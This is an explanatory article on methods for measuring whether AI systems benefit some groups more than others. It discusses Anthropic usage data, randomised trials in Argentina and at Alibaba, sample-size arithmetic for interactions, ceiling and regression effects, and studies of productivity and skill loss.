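If people get better at using AI with practice, groups that start late will benefit less at first, even with the same system. Anthropic tested for this in February 2026 by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier group's conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

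Part of that gap came from the tasks people chose. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. All the conversations took place in the same week, so improvements in Claude can't explain the gap.

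This gap would appear if people learned, but also if abler people had signed up earlier. Anthropic acknowledges this, along with a related problem: people who signed up and then gave up are missing from the data. Their absence could produce a gap of this size even if nobody learned. Suppose 100 people join and have equal numbers of conversations. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 30 of the less successful half leave over six months, the average among those who remain is about 74%, while a similar group of new users would still average 70%.

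Controlling for task and country doesn't remove either problem, because two people in the same country can have very different abilities and still bring Claude the same task. A better test would follow individuals from their first week, keep the records of those who leave, and compare each person's progress with that of newcomers using the same model. Better still, an employer could give staff access on dates chosen at random. After six months, the early and late starters would differ only in experience, provided the employer measured everyone, including those who had stopped using the system.

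The measure of success is also uncertain, because Claude judges whether each conversation succeeded, and experienced users may write in a way that makes success look more likely. On the present evidence, it is plausible that users learn with practice, but how much they learn is unknown. A government deciding whether to pay for training would need to know what causes the gap. Training could help late starters catch up if the gap comes from practice, but would help much less if it comes from the kind of people who signed up first.

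### Whether better-educated countries get better answers

For Anthropic's January 2026 report, Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each answer. Across 117 countries, those whose prompts required more schooling on average also tended to get answers that required more (a correlation of 0.925, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Anthropic took this as a sign that countries with more education may be better placed to benefit from AI, even at equal levels of use.

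The correlation shows that answers tend to match the level of the prompts, but the subject of a conversation affects both. The June 2026 report supports this reading: prompts for academic papers needed more than 16 years of education to understand and prompts for recipes fewer than ten, and kinds of output with harder prompts also had harder answers. The level of a prompt is also not the same as the education of the person typing it, since a professor may ask for a recipe too.

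A more complex answer isn't necessarily a better one. A parent who asks in plain words about a baby's rash is best served by a plain reply. More sophisticated prompts may not bring larger benefits either. Anthropic found that conversations succeeded less often in countries where prompts were more sophisticated, which suggests that people there may attempt harder tasks. Across US states, conversations succeeded more often where prompts were more sophisticated, but this relationship became statistically insignificant once Anthropic controlled for other differences.

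The Financial Times reported the January data under a headline about rich countries' greater use of AI deepening inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects that the research doesn't really support that claim. The objection is right about the evidence, though Anthropic invited the headline with its own remark about better-placed countries. Appel and colleagues had written more carefully a few months earlier that benefits may concentrate in rich regions *if* productivity gains are larger where adoption is higher. The usage logs can't establish whether gains are larger in those places.

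### Errors in usage data

The Usage Index covers one company's product. If two countries use AI equally, but Claude handles 10% of AI conversations in one and 5% in the other, the first will have twice the index. A low score may therefore mean that people prefer a rival, and the index has no meaningful score for countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Surveys that ask about AI in general avoid this problem, as do panels of households that let researchers record their web browsing.

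Locations are uncertain too. Anthropic infers a conversation's location from its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country, so Anthropic excludes conversations from VPNs that its location provider recognises. This undercounts use in countries where VPNs are popular, and conversations through any VPN that the provider misses are added to the wrong country's total. Abusive traffic can also distort the figures. Anthropic left the Seychelles and Wyoming out of its geographic analysis of the November 2025 sample because so much abusive traffic came from them.

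Accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. A family that shares one subscription looks like a single heavy user, while someone with separate accounts for home and work looks like two people. Shared accounts are probably more common where a subscription costs a larger share of people's income. If so, counting accounts would understate uptake most in poorer places.

Many people also use AI inside other products. When a bank builds its help desk on Claude, the conversations reach Anthropic through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. The Usage Index covers only Claude.ai, so a customer in Lagos who talks to that help desk every week adds nothing to Nigeria's score. Surveys also miss some of this use because people can't report AI use they haven't noticed. In August 2025, 23% of the employees Gallup surveyed didn't know whether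 their organisation had adopted AI.

Other workers know they use AI but won't admit it, perhaps because their employer forbids it or because they fear looking replaceable. An anonymous survey helps, and a list experiment can help more. Researchers show a random half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I use AI at work without telling my manager". If the first half average 1.8 true statements and the second half 2.1, about 30% of workers use AI without telling their manager, and none of them has had to admit it individually. The estimate is imprecise, so the method requires a large sample, especially for comparing groups.

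Conversations are changing too. In the June 2026 report, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges. On Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for longer and more independent work, the typical session that produced one had a single human prompt. A group that moves from chatting to delegating may seem to use AI less while getting more work out of it.

Even perfect counts of use wouldn't measure benefit, because they don't show how people would have fared without AI. Some employees use AI only because their manager insists, and Claude judged that about a third of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 did not succeed. A programmer who starts five conversations before getting code that works counts five times as much as a tenant who learns from a single answer that her eviction notice is invalid and keeps her home.

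## Testing whether some groups gain more than others

Logs and surveys show who uses an AI system. To find out whether one group gains more from it than another, an evaluator has to estimate the treatment effect in each group and subtract:

**Difference in effects = effect in one group − effect in the other**

To tell whether a system narrows or widens the gap between stronger and weaker performers, an evaluator needs each group's average score both with and without the system. If trainee translators average 70 out of 100 with an AI tool and experienced translators average 75, the tool may have narrowed a 20-point gap to 5 or created a gap where there was none.

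### Random assignment within each group

The most reliable design divides each group at random into people who get the system and people who don't. Tossing a coin for everyone in a company works well for large groups but can split small ones unevenly. If ten employees are blind, there is about an 11% chance that eight or more of them get the same assignment. Picking five of the ten at random to get the system guarantees an even split. *Teaching Econometrics with AI*, a plan for a trial with 385 students, uses this approach, randomising within categories such as gender and type of high school.

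Researchers can't assign people an education or a disability. A trial can therefore show that AI helps less educated people more, but not that their education is the reason, because they may also have different jobs and less experience with AI. Trials also rely on the assumption that one participant's use of AI doesn't affect another's results, which is doubtful when they share an office.

### An experiment in Argentina

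In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to measure how effects differ between education groups. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The 520 "less educated" participants had finished high school and completed less than half of any further degree, while the other 654 had completed more than half of one.

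Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, along with a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and could earn up to about $18 for doing well. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had already been given the report.

GPT-5-mini graded each reply ten times for content and writing. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated with the model's at above 0.9. The scores below are in standard deviations, and zero is the average for less educated people without AI.

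| Group | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less educated | 0.000 | 1.242 | +1.242 |
| More educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | +0.834 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | −0.408 |

The effect of AI was 1.242 SD for less educated people and 0.834 SD for more educated people, a difference of 0.408 SD. Subtracting this from the original gap of 0.548 SD between the groups leaves 0.139 SD (after rounding), so AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it.

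An estimate's standard error measures how far chance typically moves it from the true value. Here the difference in effects has a standard error of 0.122, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.65 SD. AI clearly narrowed the performance gap on this task, but the amount is uncertain. The size of the remaining gap is also uncertain, and Cruces and colleagues could not rule out that it was zero.

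Straight after the task, everyone explained the root cause of the problem and answered two multiple-choice questions about it, all without AI. Less educated people who had done the task with the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had done it without. But among people who had been given AI, the more educated were now ahead by 0.200 SD, compared with 0.300 SD among those who never had it. These SDs come from a different test than the task itself, so they don't show that the less educated kept 0.171 of their original 1.242 SD gain.

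The experiment covers a single task, done outside any firm. Sessions averaged 21 minutes, and the task took about ten. Cruces and colleagues deliberately avoided firms because employers hire people with similar education for similar jobs, which leaves little variation in education to study. As a result, the experiment has no customers, colleagues or wages. The researchers warn that the levelling could weaken or reverse with more capable models, or in work that depends more on coordinating with people. The participants may also be unusual, since the survey companies sent 74,449 invitations and the task required a computer.

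### Being offered a system and using it

The effects in the table are effects of being offered AI. Some people ignored the assistant, and some in the control group seem to have used AI against the rules. To estimate the effect of using it, an evaluator divides by the difference that the offer made to uptake:

**Effect of using = effect of being offered / (uptake with the offer − uptake without it)**

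Among the less educated, 81% of those offered the assistant used it, and Cruces and colleagues suspected 11% of the control group of using AI, a difference of 70 percentage points. For the more educated, the difference was 71 points. Dividing the effect of the offer by this difference gives an effect of use of about 1.242 / 0.70 = 1.77 SD for the less educated and 0.834 / 0.71 = 1.17 SD for the more educated. The less educated still gain more because the offer changed uptake by almost the same amount in each group.

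The formula is valid only if the offer affects results solely through use of the system. It estimates the effect only for people who use the system because of the offer, so it can't show how the system would affect people who refuse the offer.

Unequal uptake can change the comparison considerably. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. The company gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions during chats. The researchers sorted the agents into fifths by their customer ratings from the previous four weeks.

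| Agents | Chats in which they used AI | Effect of the offer on ratings (1 to 5) | Effect of using AI in every chat instead of none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-rated fifth | 39.3% | +0.812 | +2.144 |
| Highest-rated fifth | 18.3% | −0.283 | −1.514 |

The top agents' loss from being offered the assistant is about a third the size of the bottom agents' gain. The ratio rises to about 70% when the estimates measure the effect of using it, because the top agents mostly avoided the assistant. The effect of the offer is the right basis for deciding whether to make the tool available. A manager thinking of making it compulsory needs the effect of use, but the estimates in the last column extrapolate a long way because hardly any agents used the tool in every chat. Both sets of estimates may also exaggerate the difference between the groups, because the ratings used to sort the agents partly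 reflected luck.

### When random assignment is impossible

An employer that won't use a lottery to choose who gets an AI system may still introduce it in one office before another. If an insurer gives its Leeds office an AI assistant in March and its Cardiff office the same assistant in June, Cardiff's results between those months provide an estimate of how Leeds would have done without it.

| Claims handled per week | Leeds, February → April | Cardiff, February → April | Estimated effect |
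| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New staff | 20 → 26 | 20 → 22 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Experienced staff | 40 → 43 | 40 → 42 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The effect is three claims a week larger for new staff. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if the offices start at different levels, but it assumes that without the assistant, each group in Leeds would have changed by as much as the same group in Cardiff. If Leeds also began a training course for new staff in March, the estimated effect of the assistant would include the effect of the course. Checking several months of earlier data helps, because groups that were already diverging would probably have kept diverging.

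Choosing the order of the offices at random is better still. Alibaba's experiment was a rollout of this kind, but with individual agents instead of offices. The control group got the assistant on 20 February 2024, the day after the four-week comparison ended. Everyone had it from then on, so the experiment can't show longer-term effects.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a first-year economics course at a UK university, taught in two halves. In 2024/25 the students received AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides, all checked by a tutor, but only for the second half. The previous year's students had none. The study had only two years of data and did not assign the materials by lottery. Between the two years, marks in the second half improved by 2.34 out of 50 relative to marks in the first.

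That comparison accounts for one year's students being better at economics in general, but not for them being better at the second half of the course in particular. Students may also have moved revision time from the first half to the second, which had the new materials. This would raise their marks in the second half and lower them in the first, so there would appear to be a gain even if nobody learned more overall.

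About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks, and the share of marks below 60%, an important grade boundary, fell by 24.7 percentage points. When Dang and Nguyen removed the lowest scorers from the earlier year, the share below 60% still fell, but the average gain weakened. The fall in marks below 60% is therefore stronger evidence than the average gain that the materials helped weaker students. But each year had only 85 students, and the two years had different students, so the study compares the bottom of one class with the bottom of another instead of following the same group.

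### How many people the comparison needs

A study large enough to detect an overall effect is often much too small to detect a difference in effect between groups, which is called an interaction. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

Suppose *N* people take part, half of them with AI, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. An average over *n* people has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The overall effect is one average over *N*/2 people minus another, so its standard error is

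√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

Now split the participants into two equal groups, such as new and experienced staff. The difference in effects combines four averages, each over *N*/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

When a sample is split into two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is about twice that of the overall effect. If the difference is also half as large as the overall effect, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the difference as reliably as the overall effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

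Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an overall effect of 0.2 SD then takes 784 people, while detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups' effects takes 12,544.

The factor of 16 applies when the difference between groups is half the overall effect. If AI saves one group 30 minutes and the other 10, the overall effect and the difference are both 20 minutes, and four times the sample is enough. If it saves one group 40 minutes and the other none, the difference is twice the overall effect and no extra people are needed.

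If 100 people were enough to detect an effect in a trial of one group, showing that the effect disappears in a second group takes at least 400 people in total, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. If the effect is instead 70% smaller in the second group, the same arithmetic gives about 800.

In the Argentine experiment, 1,174 people were enough because the effects were so large. The difference in effects between groups was only about 40% of the average effect, but that was still 0.4 SD. The study's public registration, *Does large language model technology really equalize low- and high-skill workers?* (Cruces, 2025), reported pilot effects of 0.8 SD for the less skilled and 0.3 SD for the more skilled, along with a calculation that about 600 people would be enough to detect the difference. The actual difference was smaller than in the pilot, so 600 people would have given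 only about a 70% chance of detecting it.

Too small a sample also distorts the differences that turn out significant. In Gelman's main example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When it does find a significant difference, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can pass the test. Evaluators should report the difference from such a study with its confidence interval and accept that the answer is uncertain.

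### Differences that are only chance

A common mistake is to test each group separately, find a significant effect in one but not the other, and conclude that only the first group benefits. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* (Gelman, 2005) gives an example with two estimated effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

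On the follow-up questions in Argentina, the less educated gained a significant 0.171 SD from having had AI earlier, while the more educated gained 0.071 SD, which was not significant. The difference between these effects was 0.100 SD with a standard error of 0.118, which Cruces and colleagues correctly reported as not significant. The results therefore don't establish that only the less educated retained a benefit, or that the two groups gained equally. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly larger gain for the more educated to an advantage of about 0.33 SD for the less educated.

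Even results that look far apart may not differ reliably. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no true effect. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that two identical experiments could, by chance, give p-values of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and 0.005, which they would call strong evidence.

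Testing the difference directly avoids this mistake, but the risk of a false alarm still grows with the number of tests, and comparing every pair among five regions takes ten tests. One remedy is to divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for each of the ten, but keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given difference then requires about 70% more people.

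Naming one main comparison in advance takes fewer resources. Cruces registered the scoring scheme and the comparison between skill groups in August 2025, before the experiment began. Researchers can still explore other groups, but should present anything they find as an idea to test in the next study.

### Gains in tasks and gains in per cent

Two evaluators can agree on every measurement and still disagree about who gained more. Suppose an AI tool has the following effects on a novice and an expert.

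| | Tasks per hour before | Tasks per hour after | Gain in tasks | Gain in per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Expert | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Gap | 4 | 4.2 | | |

The novice gains more in percentage terms, so the tool narrows the relative gap, but the expert gains more tasks per hour, so the absolute gap widens. If both earn £5 per task, the expert's hourly pay rises by £6 and the novice's by £5, so the gain in tasks is the relevant measure for a question about income. For an employer who wants to know how many novices it would take to replace one expert, the relevant measure is the ratio of the expert's output to the novice's, which has fallen from 3 to 2.4.

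In the Argentine data, AI appears to have a strong levelling effect when gains are measured in percentage points, but almost none when they are measured as the proportional fall in failures. AI raised the share of less educated people who found the root cause of the problem from 49.5% to 84.1%, a gain of 34.6 percentage points. Among the more educated, the share rose from 64.7% to 88.1%, a gain of 23.4 points. AI cut the share who missed the root cause by 69% among the less educated and 66% among the more educated.

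Which of these units is right depends on the decision at stake, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. The evaluator should also report each group's figures with and without AI so that readers can calculate the results in the other units.

### Ceiling effects

A test with a maximum score can make an AI system seem to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker performers more than it does. Suppose an AI tool improves everyone's work by 20 points, but the marking scheme stops at 100. Someone who scored 60 rises to 80, while someone who scored 90 can rise only to 100. The stronger person seems to gain half as much because the other 10 points are above the maximum.

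Cruces and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect by counting how many people with AI scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10. About 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated did. Most people had room to score higher, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it may have hidden some of the more educated group's gain. The less educated did not gain more on completion time, which has no top mark. AI saved them about 1.0 minute and the more educated about 1.5, though that difference could be chance.

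Harder tasks reduce the problem, as long as weaker participants can still attempt them. If nearly everyone in a group scores zero with or without AI, the test can't measure their progress either.

### Regression to the mean

Grouping people by an earlier score creates a different illusion of levelling, through regression to the mean. Anyone's score in a given month reflects both ability and luck. The people at the bottom that month have, on average, had unusually bad luck, so they tend to do better the next month even if nothing changes. Those at the top tend to do worse because their good luck doesn't last.

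Suppose customers rate a company's support staff 3.5 out of 5 on average. In January the bottom fifth average 2.5 and the top fifth 4.5, and 60% of each group's distance from the average reflects lasting differences. In February the bottom fifth will average 3.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.9 and the top fifth 4.1, so the gap will shrink from 2.0 points to 1.2. If the company had introduced an AI tool that had no effect on 1 February, before-and-after data would make it look as if the tool had helped weak staff and harmed strong ones.

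A control group solves the problem if the evaluator sorts the controls into fifths in the same way and compares each fifth with the matching fifth of controls, which regresses just as much. Without a control group, an evaluator can sort people by their scores in one month and use a different month as the "before" figure. Grouping by education, as in Argentina, also avoids the problem because luck in last month's scores doesn't change anyone's schooling.

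Even a randomised experiment can give misleading results if the analysis doesn't compare like with like. Among Alibaba agents with the assistant, ratings of the lowest-rated fifth rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. Ni and colleagues estimate that the assistant raised this group's ratings by 0.81, which implies that none of the rise came from regression to the mean. Some regression is likely, though, because agents averaged about 37 ratings each in the earlier four weeks, and individual ratings varied so much that luck alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points.

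The likely reason is that the analysis subtracts changes shared by all agents on a given day, but doesn't appear to subtract the change among control agents in each fifth. If so, part of the bottom group's gain and part of the top group's loss would have happened without the assistant. Comparing agents who had the assistant with control agents in the same fifth would show how much. The small overall improvement in ratings, 0.04 points, doesn't have this problem, because random assignment spread lucky and unlucky agents evenly between the assistant and control groups.

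## Checking that a reported gain is real and lasts

Evaluators often have to judge gains that others report, such as a supplier's claim that its users save five hours a week. Even a well-run trial shows only how a system changed one score over one period. Before counting either kind of result as a benefit, an evaluator should check whether measurements agree with what users report, whether the extra output is worth having, what people can do once they no longer have the system, and whether the result is too old to rely on.

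### Self-reports and measured time

Asking people how much time AI saves them is easy, and Lazer and colleagues relied on such answers to compare graduates with other workers. But respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' guesses about how AI affected their speed with recorded times. Experienced programmers picked tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). But the developers thought AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*, so a survey of them would have recorded a loss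 as a gain.

That result applies to the tools of February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

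METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that might take it away for half their tasks, even though it paid $50 an hour for work they chose. The first trial had paid $150, so the lower pay probably put people off too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks from the study. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

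Leaving out one task of that kind can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 34.4, a saving of 39%. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving drops to 10%.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The slowdown therefore applies to the tasks people were willing to risk doing without it.

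METR's options for future trials include shorter and better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It also still uses surveys, and in one from May 2026 it asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since a person can finish sooner without producing anything more useful. An evaluator who relies on a survey can time a random sample of tasks in each group to see how far off the answers are. If two groups each save ten minutes but one reports 20 and the other 12, the survey will show a gap in benefit that doesn't exist.

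### More output and more value

A measurement can be accurate and still track the wrong thing, as when the broadband company closed more tickets without fixing many more faults. Software companies keep detailed records of their work, so researchers can see how much of a gain in activity reaches customers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, accepted pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise.

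AI may not explain all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once, and better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI could have caused it. Two other methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

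The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the gain had drawbacks that a count of pull requests does not measure. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

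*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effects of AI tools at several stages, from writing code to the use of new apps. The study used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

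| Measure | Change | What it captures | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +180% | Coding activity | Whether anyone needs the code |
| Pull requests per developer | +109% | Changes put forward for shared code | Reviewers' time, value to customers |
| Share of pull requests that undo earlier ones | No rise | Faults bad enough for someone to reverse a change | Faults nobody has noticed, harder upkeep |
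| Releases | +30% | Versions that developers publish | Whether people want them |
| Early use of new apps | No rise | Downloads or ratings | Slow starters, companies' internal software |

The second and third rows come from He and colleagues, and the others come from Demirer and colleagues. The result in the last row may arise because the additional apps are poor or because people need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

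Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage still needs. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and ρ reflects how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. Their estimates imply that ρ is −3, so the extra material is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. They estimated ρ from the same shrinkage it is meant to explain, so other causes remain possible. For example, developers may write more throwaway code because it now takes so little effort. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should measure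 as close to the final customer as the data allow.

### What remains without the tool

A person may produce better work with an AI system but learn less from doing it. To check for this, researchers take the system away and test everyone under the same conditions.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

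The largest gap was in questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations or stuck to conceptual questions averaged 65% or more on the quiz, compared with under 40% for people who left the coding or debugging to the assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so those who learned more may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The researchers also had to watch screen recordings to enforce the rules. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it.

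*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three similar trials with 1,222 people in the US. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, with or without a GPT-5 assistant that supplied answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more questions. Participants could skip any question, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

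| Trial | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. In the second trial, they tested everyone before the practice began. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In that trial, 61% of AI users mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the questions alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

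The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the trials can't show whether the effect fades by the next day or builds up over years. Participants also earned the same amount whatever they scored. Someone who has just lost access to a helpful assistant may not bother with a fraction problem when nothing depends on it, but might try harder at work.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, but its evidence about cause is weaker. Yao used records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among people who had not reached two elite contests that ban AI, a pattern one standard deviation more typical of AI use was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points,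 or 6% of the average gain. Among people who had reached them, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

For one of those contests, Yao also looked at competitors who had started on Codeforces in the AI era. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. He suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who use it to avoid practising and leave those who use it to practise. The data fit that explanation, but the AI pattern includes solving problems at the first attempt, which talented programmers also do without AI.

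Losing access to AI doesn't always reveal a loss of skill. In the Argentine experiment, less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better on the follow-up questions than those who hadn't. Yao describes a call-centre study in which staff handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than before they first used it. He also cites a three-month experiment in which senior patent lawyers who had used AI beat the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly.

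### When unassisted skill matters

Losing a skill reduces someone's benefit only if they will need that skill. A café owner who translates menus with AI loses little by never learning Italian. For a learner, the score without AI is often the main outcome, because later skills build on earlier ones, as algebra builds on fractions.

If the tool is nearly always available, even a large loss of unaided skill can be worth accepting. Suppose an insurance clerk settles 20 claims a day by hand and 26 with an assistant, and that after a year of relying on it she could settle only 16 by hand. If the assistant fails one day in 20, she averages 0.95 × 26 + 0.05 × 16 = 25.5 claims a day, well above the 20 she settled before she had it.

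An average is a poor guide when one bad day can do serious harm. Yao cites a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, but whether AI caused it matters to a patient whose doctor is working without AI that day.

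People also need unassisted skill to catch the tool's mistakes. The weak debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial are therefore more worrying than a general fall in marks, especially for junior programmers whose job is increasingly to check AI-written code. Their employer may gain from their faster work for years, while they lose skills they would have taken to their next job. An evaluation that measures only output would not capture that loss.

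### How results age

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster. At that time, Copilot mostly completed lines as people typed. Two years later, METR found a slowdown with more capable tools, but it studied experienced programmers working on their own projects, so the two results don't show that AI coding tools got worse.

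A fairer comparison applies one method to several generations of tools. Using this approach, Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by 36%, while agents that work alongside the developer added 109%. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late 2025. Applying the autocomplete figure to that group would have greatly underestimated their gain.

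He and colleagues, by contrast, found that gains in their company grew as each developer used AI more, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases. But few non-users remained, only 36 after the last release, and any improvement that reached both groups would have cancelled out in the comparison. The disagreement matters for people who start late, because they would benefit from better models straight away but would still have to catch up on practice.

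Findings about who gains are no more settled:

- Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three company trials of autocomplete and found a 26% rise in completed tasks. Shen and Tamkin note that less experienced programmers gained more.
- Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, for every generation of tools.
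- *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports that the benefits seem to go to experienced developers.
- He and colleagues found no significant difference between grades of engineer.

These studies differ in their tools, their measures and the people they cover, so the studies' age may not explain why they disagree. Even so, a 2023 finding about novices may not hold for agents that can finish a day's work alone.

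Findings that depend on how people behave are more likely to hold when the model changes than findings that depend on the model itself. Users will still be guessing when they estimate the time they save, and people who let the system do their work will still get less practice. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with more autonomous tools. Bottlenecks in human review will last only as long as humans do the reviewing. An evaluator should remeasure the size of the gain, who gets it, the system's error rate and the number of users.

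The comparison also needs updating. In 2023 the alternative to a company's AI system was often no AI at all, but in late 2026 it may be a free chatbot that staff already use at home. So a new system can be much better than the one in an old trial and still bring a smaller benefit. Keeping the original tasks and marking scheme makes the trial cheaper to repeat, but the evaluator should also retest people without AI, since their skills may have changed.

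### Who ran and paid for the studies

Many of these studies depended on companies that sell AI, because those companies have the data.

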